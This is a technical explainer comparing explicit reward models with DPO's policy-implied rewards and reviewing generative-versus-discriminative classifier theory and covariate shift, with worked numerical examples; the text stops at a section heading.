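# Explicit reward models and policy-implied rewards compared through generative and discriminative estimation

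## What are explicit and policy-implied rewards?

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue almost any passage plausibly, whether or not the continuation is true or useful. A later stage, usually called alignment or preference training, uses human judgements to push the model towards the answers people want. Most of these judgements are comparisons, because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write the ideal answer. From enough comparisons, developers can estimate a reward, a number for each prompt and response that is higher for better responses.

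There are two common ways to get that number out of a language model. One is to add a small scoring layer to the model, which gives an explicit reward model. The other is to calculate the number, without an added layer, from the probabilities of a model that has already gone through preference training. This gives the policy-implied reward, which papers mostly call the implicit reward. It comes from *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which also introduced the training method known as DPO.

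### From tokens to preferences

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. Given a prompt $x$ and the response so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole response $y$ is the product of these:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{k}\pi(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})$$

Here $y_k$ is the $k$-th token and $y_{<k}$ is the sequence of tokens before it. The model maps each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. Such a map is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The product is tiny for all but short responses, so in practice we add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

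The network computes each factor in two steps. It first turns the text so far into a hidden representation $h$, a long vector of numbers that encodes much of the text's meaning. An unembedding matrix $U$, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, then turns $h$ into one score per token, and the softmax function normalizes the scores into probabilities. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) separates these steps because explicit and policy-implied rewards diverge at the second step.

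The training data for both rewards consist of preference pairs. A pair is a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. To get from pairs to rewards one needs an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. This is a strong assumption because it puts all responses on a single scale and treats disagreement as noise around it. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call it unreasonable for data pooled across many raters, though they use it for most of their analysis, as nearly everyone does.

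Fitting a reward then means making the observed choices as probable as possible, or equivalently minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss over the $n$ pairs:

$$\mathcal L(r)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+)-r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

This is logistic regression on reward differences, and *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) still describes it as the standard approach to reward modelling. The loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt alone, and much of what follows relies on the freedom to add such a term.

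### The explicit reward

To build an explicit reward model, one takes a language model, removes the layer that produces next-token probabilities and puts a single vector $u$ in its place. The network reads the prompt and the complete response, and the reward is a linear score of the hidden representation at the end:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

Training adjusts $u$ and usually the rest of the network too. The trained network can rank responses but can no longer generate them. In two-stage RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), a second model, the policy, learns to produce responses that the trained network scores highly.

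### From the objective to the policy-implied reward

The second stage of RLHF does not simply maximize reward. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and a policy that drifts far enough will find nonsense that scores well, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers. So the objective charges for distance from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the policy's own starting point:

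$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\ln\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta>0$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference.

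Rafailov and colleagues start from this objective and solve it on paper. Fix a prompt, write the KL term out as an average, and divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]=\min_\pi\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

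The denominator on the right is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all responses $Z(x)$. Dividing the denominator by $Z(x)$ makes it a proper distribution, at the cost of an extra term $-\ln Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$ and so has no influence on the minimum. What is left is a KL divergence between $\pi$ and that distribution, and a KL divergence reaches zero only when its two arguments are equal. The best policy is therefore

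$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, the best policy reweights the reference model, and each extra $\beta$ of reward multiplies a response's weight by $e$. The formula is not much use for computing $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But one can turn it round. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\ln Z(x)$$

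The awkward term $\beta\ln Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term, and it cancels in the subtraction:

$$r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

DPO puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and feeds this difference into the Bradley–Terry loss. No separate reward model is needed, and no sampling during training. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count two models in memory for DPO against four for classic RLHF, which explains a good part of its popularity. The quantity inside the loss is the policy-implied reward:

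$$r_{\text{implied}}(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\beta\sum_k\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k\mid x,y_{<k})\big]$$

Scoring responses with the policy-implied reward requires both the policy and the reference model. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, computes this token-by-token sum but leaves out $\beta$. This doesn't affect the ranking, because $\beta$ is positive and scaling all scores by a positive factor preserves their order.

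### An example with numbers

This example uses the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and two responses, "It's Canberra" and "It's Sydney". For simplicity, each response is two tokens, and hidden representations have two entries instead of thousands. All the numbers are invented. In the probability rows, each product is the probability of "It's" times the probability of the city that follows.

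| | It's Canberra | It's Sydney |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden representation $h_{x,y}$ | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Explicit reward with $u=(0.9,-0.3)$ | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Probability under the reference model | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| Probability under the trained policy | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| Ratio of policy to reference | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Policy-implied reward with $\beta=0.5$ | 0.64 | −0.05 |

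Both rewards rank the Canberra answer first. Its explicit reward is 1.2 higher than the other answer's, which the Bradley–Terry model converts into a 77% chance that a person prefers it. Its policy-implied reward is 0.69 higher, which converts into a 67% chance. The shared opening "It's" adds the same amount to both answers' policy-implied rewards, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

The trained policy still generates "It's Sydney" twice as often as "It's Canberra". Its implied reward nevertheless ranks the pair correctly, because the reward measures how much training has changed each answer's probability, and training has made "It's Canberra" more likely and "It's Sydney" less likely.

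### When the two methods must agree

Suppose a prompt had only a thousand possible responses, and each method could keep a table with one free number per response. The explicit reward's table holds the rewards themselves, and the policy's table holds scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. Any table of rewards has a matching policy, the reweighted reference model from the derivation, whose implied reward equals the original reward minus $\beta\ln Z(x)$. Conversely, any policy's implied reward is itself a table of rewards. The two methods can therefore represent exactly the same reward differences within a prompt. The loss depends only on these differences, so the differences that minimize it for one method also minimize it for the other.

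Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, each class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one member of the form $\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In that sense, DPO loses no generality by writing the reward as a log ratio. It picks the member of each class whose matching policy sums to one without normalization.

The proof lets the policy be any distribution. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that this amounts to treating the policy as a table, unlike in practice, where one well-known OpenAI system paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion. However, the result also holds under a weaker condition. Swamy and colleagues show that, with any amount of preference data, two-stage RLHF and direct training arrive at the same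 policy whenever the reward models and the policies cover the same set of reward functions. This requires both optimizations to be exact and, for the version with a reference model, the ideal policy to be one the policy model can represent.

A table cannot generalize, though, because a comparison between two responses changes only their two entries. If both methods start with zero reward differences, the difference between any two responses that never appeared in training stays at zero, and both methods rank the pair at random. To rank new responses better than that, a model needs shared parameters, which are adjusted by comparisons between some responses and also used by others. Real language models have only shared parameters, and the two rewards use them differently. The explicit reward applies one vector $u$ to a summary of the whole text. The policy-implied reward uses the row of $U$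 for the token actually written at each position and compares it with the rows for the alternative tokens.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three responses and a policy whose single adjustable parameter is shared among them. The preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Yet for a large enough $\beta$ and certain numbers of comparisons per pair, DPO learns a policy that favours the second-best response. With a separate parameter for each response and enough comparisons, the fitted rewards would rank all three correctly.

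So if the two rewards disagree about unseen answers, the cause must be how the parameters are shared, the path training takes through them, or the data, rather than the algebra of DPO. The data can be a cause because many reward functions fit a finite set of pairs equally well.

### Measuring a reward

The usual test of a reward is its ranking accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half. If a reward ranks 140 of 200 pairs correctly and ties on 10, its accuracy is 145/200, or 72.5%. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy does not depend on $\beta$ or any prompt-only constant, so it is a fair way to compare rewards on different scales. However, it does not account for margins, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

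Perfect accuracy is often unattainable because the people who supply the labels disagree. In Rafailov and colleagues' human study of summaries, raters agreed 65% of the time when the two summaries came from systems of similar quality, and 87% of the time when one system was clearly worse. An accuracy of 70% can therefore be poor or excellent, depending on how close in quality the two responses in each pair are.

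The source of the held-out pairs matters even more. In-distribution pairs come from the same source as the training data. All other pairs involve some shift, and researchers classify these shifts in different ways. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, separate changes in the prompts from changes in the responses. For a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. For a response shift, they kept the prompts of UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, and had other models, two versions of Llama 3, write new responses.

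Another model's answers may differ from the originals in content and quality as well as in phrasing, so a response shift of that sort combines several changes. Razin and colleagues isolate the phrasing with token-level shifts, in which the test responses keep the meaning of the originals but use different words. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. In a domain shift, both prompts and responses come from another kind of task, such as mathematics or code after training on general chat. Both labels depend on how the test data relate to the training data, so the same set of mathematics problems is a domain shift for a reward trained on chat and, in their classification, a token-level shift for one trained on other mathematics problems.

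### Good rankers and good policies

Ranking accuracy describes a reward but does not directly describe the policy trained with it. Researchers judge a policy by its responses, using either its win rate against a baseline or, in theoretical work, the value of the KL-regularized objective under the true reward, as Shi and colleagues do. In the Canberra example, the policy ranks the answers correctly but mostly gives the wrong one. Two equally accurate rewards may also differ in how well they train a policy, because reinforcement learning needs a reward that gives responses clearly different scores. Razin and colleagues note that small margins give the policy only a weak signal to learn from.

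The original evidence on how DPO generalizes came from policies trained to summarize Reddit posts, which Rafailov and colleagues tested on news articles. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO policy beat the human-written summaries 36% of the time, and the RLHF policy beat them 26% of the time. That was encouraging for DPO, but it is weak evidence of whether the DPO policy's implied reward would correctly rank two news summaries that the policy did not write. The paper left open how DPO compares with learning from an explicit reward in generalizing beyond the training distribution.

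Ranking matters in its own right because people use rewards directly to pick the best of several sampled answers, filter training data, and label new responses in iterative DPO, which repeatedly trains the policy on its own new output. If a reward misranks unfamiliar answers, those errors affect which answers are picked, which data is kept, and what the policy learns in the next round.

Both rewards can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. If each had a free parameter for every response, they would fit identical reward differences. Yet Lin and colleagues, and later Razin and colleagues, found that the policy-implied reward often ranks unseen answers less accurately. An older statistical theory compares generative estimators, which model how inputs and labels occur together, with discriminative estimators, which model only the label given the input.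 The pair of rewards looks similar because a policy is a distribution over text and an explicit reward is only a score. The question is whether the parallel holds well enough for the classical theory to predict when a policy-implied reward will rank worse.

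## What does classical theory say about generative and discriminative estimators?

The classical theory concerns classification, a simpler task than scoring text. A classifier predicts a label $y$, either 0 or 1, from $n$ features $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$. A generative classifier models the joint distribution $p(x,y)$ and derives $p(y\mid x)$ from it using Bayes' rule, while a discriminative classifier estimates $p(y\mid x)$ directly. Much of the theory comes from comparing naive Bayes, which is generative, with logistic regression, which is discriminative. This comparison is useful because the two share the same form of decision rule and differ only in how they estimate its parameters.

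### One linear rule, fitted in two ways

Bayes' rule splits the log odds of the two labels into a part that depends on how common each label is and a part that depends on the features:

$$\ln\frac{p(y=1\mid x)}{p(y=0\mid x)}=\ln\frac{p(y=1)}{p(y=0)}+\ln\frac{p(x\mid y=1)}{p(x\mid y=0)}$$

A classifier predicts label 1 when the total is positive. The last term is hard to estimate because even 30 yes-or-no features have about a billion combinations, most of which never appear in the training data. Naive Bayes avoids this problem by assuming that the features are independent within each class. The term then becomes a sum of log ratios, one per feature, and each can be estimated just by counting how often the feature occurs among examples with label 1 and among examples with label 0.

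The log ratio of a yes-or-no feature has only two possible values, so it equals a constant plus a weight times $x_i$. The whole rule is therefore linear:

$$b+\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_ix_i,\qquad w_i=\ln\frac{p(x_i=1\mid y=1)}{p(x_i=0\mid y=1)}-\ln\frac{p(x_i=1\mid y=0)}{p(x_i=0\mid y=0)}$$

Continuous features also give a linear rule if each has a Gaussian distribution with the same variance in both classes. *Discriminative classification with generative features* (Terner, Petersen and Wang, 2025) shows that each feature's weight is then the difference between its class means divided by its variance. Logistic regression uses the same linear formula but chooses $b$ and the $w_i$ together to make the training labels most probable given the features. It assumes nothing about how the features depend on one another.

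Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison give two redundant features as a simple case where the two methods differ. Suppose a spam filter trains on unlimited email, half of it spam. The words "winner" and "prize" always occur together, in 80% of spam and 20% of other mail. The sender is in the user's address book for 10% of spam and 90% of other mail, independently of the words within each class. With these invented numbers, the two methods learn the following rules:

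| | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Constant $b$ | −0.58 | 0.81 |
| Weight of "winner" | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| Weight of "prize" | 2.77 | 1.39 |
| Weight of known sender | −4.39 | −4.39 |
| Log odds of spam, both words and known sender | 0.58 | −0.81 |
| Error rate over all email | 20% | 10% |

For logistic regression, any two word weights that add up to 2.77 fit equally well, and the table splits the total evenly.

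Emails with both words and a known sender make up 8% of spam and 18% of other mail, so the true chance that one is spam is 8/26, or 31%. Logistic regression gets this right. Naive Bayes puts the chance at 64% because it counts the evidence from the words twice, which makes it outweigh the stronger evidence from the sender. In effect, naive Bayes classifies emails by the words alone, while logistic regression classifies them by the sender, which is the best possible rule here. More data would not help naive Bayes, since its frequencies are already exact. If the filter dropped "prize" as a feature, the independence assumption would hold and the two methods would produce the same rule.

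Ng and Jordan (2001), in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, call two classifiers a generative-discriminative pair when both come from the same parametric family of models of $p(x,y)$. The generative fit maximizes the joint likelihood of features and labels. The discriminative fit maximizes the conditional likelihood of the labels or minimizes the number of training errors. "Generative" here describes how a model is fitted. Azeraf, Monfrini and Pieczynski (2020), in *Using the Naive Bayes as a Discriminative Classifier*, show that naive Bayes can also compute $p(y\mid x)$ from the per-feature probabilities $p(y\mid x_i)$, with no model of the features, and that logistic regression is then a special case of it. So a model's formula alone does not determine whether the theory's generative or discriminative results apply to it.

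### Efficiency when the generative model is true

A generative classifier does best when its assumptions hold. Efron (1975) calculated how much less efficiently logistic regression uses data in that case. The generative classifier he studied was normal discriminant analysis, which assumes that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, with different means but a common covariance matrix. Because the matrix describes how the features vary together, the method does not need naive Bayes's independence assumption.

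Both methods then converge to the best possible rule, and only their speed differs. Efron compared their excess errors, where excess error is the expected error rate minus the lowest achievable one. The asymptotic relative efficiency of logistic regression is the excess error of discriminant analysis divided by that of logistic regression, in the limit of a large training set. Both excess errors shrink in proportion to $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, so an efficiency of 0.5 means logistic regression needs twice as many examples to do equally well.

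Efron found logistic regression typically between one half and two thirds as effective. The loss depends heavily on how far the classes overlap. Lee and Wang, in *Does Modeling Lead to More Accurate Classification?*, reproduce his figures for two equally common classes:

| Lowest achievable error | Efficiency of logistic regression |
|---|---|
| 31% | 0.995 |
| 16% | 0.90 |
| 7% | 0.64 |
| 2% | 0.34 |

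Logistic regression learns mostly from examples near the boundary between the classes, and well-separated classes have few of those. Discriminant analysis also uses the distant examples, because they help locate the class means. The result also appeared in smaller samples when Lee and Wang simulated training sets of 50 to 1,000 examples with five features. The excess errors of both methods fell almost exactly in proportion to $1/m$, and discriminant analysis had the lower excess error.

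### Ng and Jordan's theorems

Generative models of real data are rarely exactly correct, and in 2001 the prevailing view was that discriminative classifiers were almost always preferable. Ng and Jordan thought this view conflated the error a classifier ends up with and the number of examples it needs to get there.

Write $\varepsilon(h)$ for the error rate of a classifier $h$ on new examples, and add the subscript $\infty$ for its version with unlimited training data. Their result about the final error is

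$$\varepsilon(h_{\text{dis},\infty})\le\varepsilon(h_{\text{gen},\infty})$$

Ng and Jordan analyse the form of logistic regression that minimizes the number of training errors, which with enough data finds the linear rule with the lowest error. Naive Bayes also converges to a linear rule, so its error can at best equal that of logistic regression. In the spam example, naive Bayes converged to a rule with 20% error, although a linear rule with 10% error was available.

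For the speed of logistic regression they use a standard bound, which holds with high probability:

$$\varepsilon(h_{\text{dis}})\le\varepsilon(h_{\text{dis},\infty})+O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac nm\,\ln\frac mn}\right)$$

A training set of size $m$ on the order of $n$ is enough to come within a fixed margin of the final error. Linear rules with $n$ weights can match any labelling of roughly $n$ suitably placed examples, so a rule may fit a training set of that size perfectly by luck, and only more examples can reveal this. In the worst case, every method of picking a linear rule needs at least on the order of $n$ examples.

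Naive Bayes has only to estimate frequencies. Suppose a class has $k$ training examples. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that one estimated frequency is wrong by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\epsilon^2k}$. There are $2n$ such frequencies, one per feature and class, so with $k$ examples in each class the chance that any of them is wrong by that much is at most $4ne^{-2\epsilon^2k}$. Keeping this below $\delta$ requires

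$$k\ge\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}$$

With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 1,800 examples per class for 100 features, 2,700 for 10,000 and 3,600 for a million. Each hundredfold increase in features adds only about 900 examples per class. The requirement grows logarithmically because the number of estimates that might go wrong grows in proportion to $n$, but the chance that any one of them does falls exponentially with the number of examples.

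Accurate frequencies do not yet guarantee accurate predictions. The score of naive Bayes adds up $n+1$ terms, each with an error of order $\sqrt{(\ln n)/m}$, so the total may be off by $n$ times as much. That is harmless if most scores are themselves of order $n$, since errors much smaller than the scores seldom change their sign. Let $G(\tau)$ be the probability that the unlimited-data version classifies a random example correctly, but with a score within $\tau n$ of zero. These are the predictions that estimation error can spoil, and Ng and Jordan's main theorem is

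$$\varepsilon(h_{\text{gen}})\le\varepsilon(h_{\text{gen},\infty})+G\!\left(O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{m}}\right)\right)$$

The theorem assumes that neither label is vanishingly rare and that, within each class, no feature is almost always present or almost always absent. (For continuous features, the variances must not be too close to zero.) The conclusion that $m$ of order $\ln n$ suffices also requires $G$ to be small. It is small for large $n$ if a fixed fraction of the features differ between the classes by at least a fixed amount and the dependence between features within a class is not too strong.

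The requirement that a fixed fraction of features be informative is important. If only five of a thousand features are related to the label, the other 995 still receive small random weights from chance patterns in the training data. Their combined noise can outweigh the signal from the five informative ones, and the number of examples needed to suppress it again grows in proportion to $n$.

### Where the learning curves cross

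Together, the theorems allow naive Bayes to have lower error on small training sets and logistic regression to have lower error on large ones, which Ng and Jordan call the two regimes. As a rough illustration, suppose the final errors are 20% for naive Bayes and 10% for logistic regression, as in the spam example, but there are 1,000 features and the excess errors are exactly $0.1\sqrt{(\ln n)/m}$ and $0.1\sqrt{n/m}$, respectively.

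| Training examples | Naive Bayes error | Logistic regression error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 22.6% | 41.6% |
| 841 | 20.9% | 20.9% |
| 10,000 | 20.3% | 13.2% |

The curves cross at 841 examples. If the gap between the final errors were 5 percentage points instead of 10, they would cross at about 3,400. With no gap they would never cross, and naive Bayes would stay ahead. A better generative model therefore keeps its lead for longer. However, the theorems give upper bounds rather than exact curves, so a crossing is possible but not guaranteed.

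Ng and Jordan looked for this pattern in 15 datasets from the public UCI repository, with tasks such as telling handwritten 2s from 3s or predicting whether a house price is above the median. At each training size, they averaged the error over 1,000 random training-test splits. The curves mostly behaved as predicted. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on datasets that Ng and Jordan considered too small for it to do so. *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”* (Xue and Titterington, 2008) counts six such cases. More recently, Terner and colleagues reran the comparison on six of the original datasets and got curves of the same general shape.

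The experiments may have favored naive Bayes on small training sets. Naive Bayes used the customary add-one smoothing for its counts, while logistic regression had no regularization, the penalty that practitioners normally use to limit overfitting. When many linear rules separated the training data perfectly, the experiment picked one at random. Ng and Jordan treat regularization as a change of model family and leave it out of their analysis. That is reasonable for a theorem, but it makes the lead of naive Bayes on small training sets weaker evidence about classifiers in practice.

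### Does the advantage come from being generative?

Efron found that a generative classifier saves a constant factor of data, whereas Ng and Jordan found a saving that grows without limit as features are added. Ng and Jordan attribute the difference largely to the covariance matrix. Efron's classifier estimates a full covariance matrix, which it cannot invert with fewer than about $n$ examples, where $n$ is the number of features. Naive Bayes avoids this problem by assuming a diagonal matrix. Liang and Jordan (2008), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of Generative, Discriminative, and Pseudolikelihood Estimators*, add that the proof works because naive Bayes breaks into separate small estimation problems with closed-form solutions, a property that does not define generative estimators. Much of the gap between data requirements that grow with $\ln n$ and with $n$ therefore comes from the independence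 assumption. A generative model without such an assumption may still use data more efficiently, but Ng and Jordan's theorem does not guarantee it logarithmic growth.

Xue and Titterington doubt that the two regimes are reliable at all. They object that naive Bayes assumes independent features while logistic regression does not, so comparing them confounds the fitting method with that assumption. When they repeated the experiments on the eight datasets with continuous features, discriminant analysis with a diagonal covariance matrix showed the two regimes in all eight, but discriminant analysis with a full matrix showed them in six. The full-matrix version beat logistic regression on small training sets and roughly matched it on large ones. On the seven discrete datasets, naive Bayes and logistic regression showed the two regimes in only three.

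They also simulated 16 datasets with known distributions. When the data met a generative classifier's assumptions, that classifier did best at every training size tested, so the curves did not cross. On log-normal data, which badly violate those assumptions, logistic regression generally did better, and there was no convincing sign that the generative classifiers approached their final error faster. The curves seem to cross only when the generative model is wrong but not badly wrong. The simulations used only two features, so they cannot test claims about how the amount of data needed grows with the number of features.

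They conclude that no general rule determines which method is better for a real dataset, and that the choice depends on whether one has more confidence in the model of $p(x,y)$ or of $p(y\mid x)$.

### How misspecification reverses the order

Liang and Jordan make the dependence on a correct model precise for exponential families, a broad class of models that includes naive Bayes with yes-or-no features. They measure risk by log-loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label) rather than error rate. They divide the excess risk into approximation error, which remains even with unlimited data, and estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample.

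If the model family contains the true distribution, neither estimator has any approximation error, and the generative one has lower or equal estimation error. In a simple example, $x$ and $y$ are independent fair coin flips, and the model has one parameter for the case $x=0$, $y=1$ and another for $x=1$, $y=1$. When the number of training examples $m$ is large, the average estimation error is $\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac1m$ for the generative fit and $\tfrac1m$ for the discriminative fit, so the discriminative fit needs a third more data to reach the same error. Changing either parameter also changes how often each value of $x$ occurs, so the inputs alone carry information about the parameters, which the discriminative fit does not use.

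Under misspecification the order reverses for both approximation error and estimation error. The discriminative estimator has the lower approximation error because it minimizes the quantity that the test measures. Its estimation error also shrinks faster, at the rate $1/m$ against $1/\sqrt m$ in general for the generative estimator, so quadrupling the data cuts it to a quarter instead of a half. The rates differ because the discriminative estimator settles at the minimum of the risk, where the risk is flat and small parameter errors have only a second-order effect, while the generative estimator settles where the risk has a nonzero slope and the same errors have a first-order effect.

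Liang and Jordan tested this on part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. They fitted the same set of roughly 2 million features both ways, first on about 38,000 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They then sampled artificial sentences from the fitted generative model to get data for which that model was exactly true.

| Test accuracy | Generative fit | Discriminative fit |
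|---|---|---|
| Real sentences | 93.5% | 95.6% |
| Artificial sentences | 89.8% | 87.9% |

The theory predicts this reversal, but the experiment does not isolate its cause. The artificial training set had only 1,000 sentences, so the amount of data changed along with whether the model was correct, and a small sample favours the generative estimator anyway. Liang and Jordan also note that the theorem describes the limit of large samples, where even a tiny misspecification eventually determines which estimator does better. They would still expect the generative estimator to do better with a slightly wrong model and a moderate sample.

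### More classes and deep features

Ng and Jordan's analysis covered only two classes and assumed that logistic regression minimizes training errors directly, which is computationally impractical. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) extend the analysis to any fixed number of classes and to logistic regression trained on the usual logistic loss. They prove that naive Bayes needs on the order of $\ln n$ examples and logistic regression on the order of $n$.

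The new step bounds excess error by about $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess logistic loss. This bound requires the best linear rule's logistic loss to be close to the lowest that any rule could achieve. If the gap between the two is up to $\nu$, the theorem covers only margins of error of at least $\sqrt{2\nu}$.

Zheng and colleagues then tried both classifiers on features from seven pretrained image networks. They froze each network and trained only the classifier on top, using two standard image collections, one with 10 classes and one with 100. Naive Bayes approached its final error faster in all 14 combinations, but the two regimes appeared in only eight, since approaching the final error quickly does not help much when that error is too high.

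The crossing occurred in all six combinations whose networks were trained on images with labels or captions, but in only two of the eight whose networks were trained on images alone. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that supervised training produces features that vary more within a class and separate the classes better, both of which speed up naive Bayes in their proof.

However, the paper's measurements show that the proof fits these networks only loosely. The proof needs a bound on the probability that a score lies near zero, and that bound is informative only if it is below 1. Even with the estimates for CLIP, which are the most favourable, the bound falls below 1 only with more than about 150,000 features, and such networks have a few thousand at most. The theorem explains how the need for data grows with $n$, but not how many images either classifier needs in practice.

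### What the theory holds fixed

All these comparisons depend on keeping the following the same for both estimators:

- **The family of decision rules.** Both estimators must choose from one set, such as all linear rules. Otherwise nothing guarantees that the discriminative one ends up at least as good. In simulations by Terner and colleagues, naive Bayes seemed to reach a lower final error than logistic regression on Gaussian data. But the two classes had different covariances, and the software fitted a separate variance for each class, which allowed naive Bayes a curved boundary.
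- **The features.** Both classifiers receive the same $x$, fixed in advance. Neither learns its own representation of the input, and Zheng and colleagues preserve this condition by freezing the networks.
- **The test distribution.** Training and test examples are independent draws from a single distribution, and error means the average error over new draws from it.

The generative and discriminative estimators differ only in their objective, which is joint likelihood for the first and conditional likelihood for the second. The theorems therefore compare objectives, on test data from the training distribution. They do not compare two ways of computing a score, such as a linear layer and a sum of token log probabilities, when the objective is the same. They also do not extend to shifted data, because a rule with the lowest average error on one distribution can still do badly on examples that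 are rare in that distribution.

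## Which kind of classifier holds up better when the data shift?

A spam filter trained on a company's email may later sort a university's. The senders and subjects differ, but any given message is equally likely to be spam in both places. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes between training and testing while $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same. Other shifts change $p(y\mid x)$ too, or add labels that were missing in training. Covariate shift is the easiest case to analyse, and how well a classifier holds up under it depends mostly on whether its model is correct.

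### Covariate shift with a correct model

Suppose a discriminative model $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ equals the truth at some parameter value $\theta^*$. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives a short argument for why the shift then does no lasting harm. At any single input $x$, with the label $Y$ drawn from its true distribution,

$$\mathbb E\big[\ln p_{\theta^*}(Y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\ln p_{\theta}(Y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\ge 0$$

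No parameter value beats $\theta^*$ at any input, so none beats it on average, whichever inputs happen to be common. Maximum likelihood converges to $\theta^*$ on the training inputs, and $\theta^*$ is still the best choice for the test inputs. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that ordinary maximum likelihood is optimal here in large samples. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) adds that no algorithm does better by more than a constant factor. With $m$ training examples, the loss on the test inputs shrinks roughly in proportion to

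$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1}\big)}{m}$$

The Fisher information matrices $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ measure how precisely the training and test inputs determine each parameter. The expression is large if the test predictions depend on a parameter that the training inputs hardly determine.

The spam filter is an extreme case. "Winner" and "prize" always appear together in its training emails, so those emails determine only the sum of the two word weights, 2.77. In an email with only "winner", that word could therefore contribute 2.77, 0, or anything in between, and more training emails of the same kind wouldn't determine which. A correct model is safe only if the training inputs vary enough to determine its parameters.

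### Covariate shift with a wrong model

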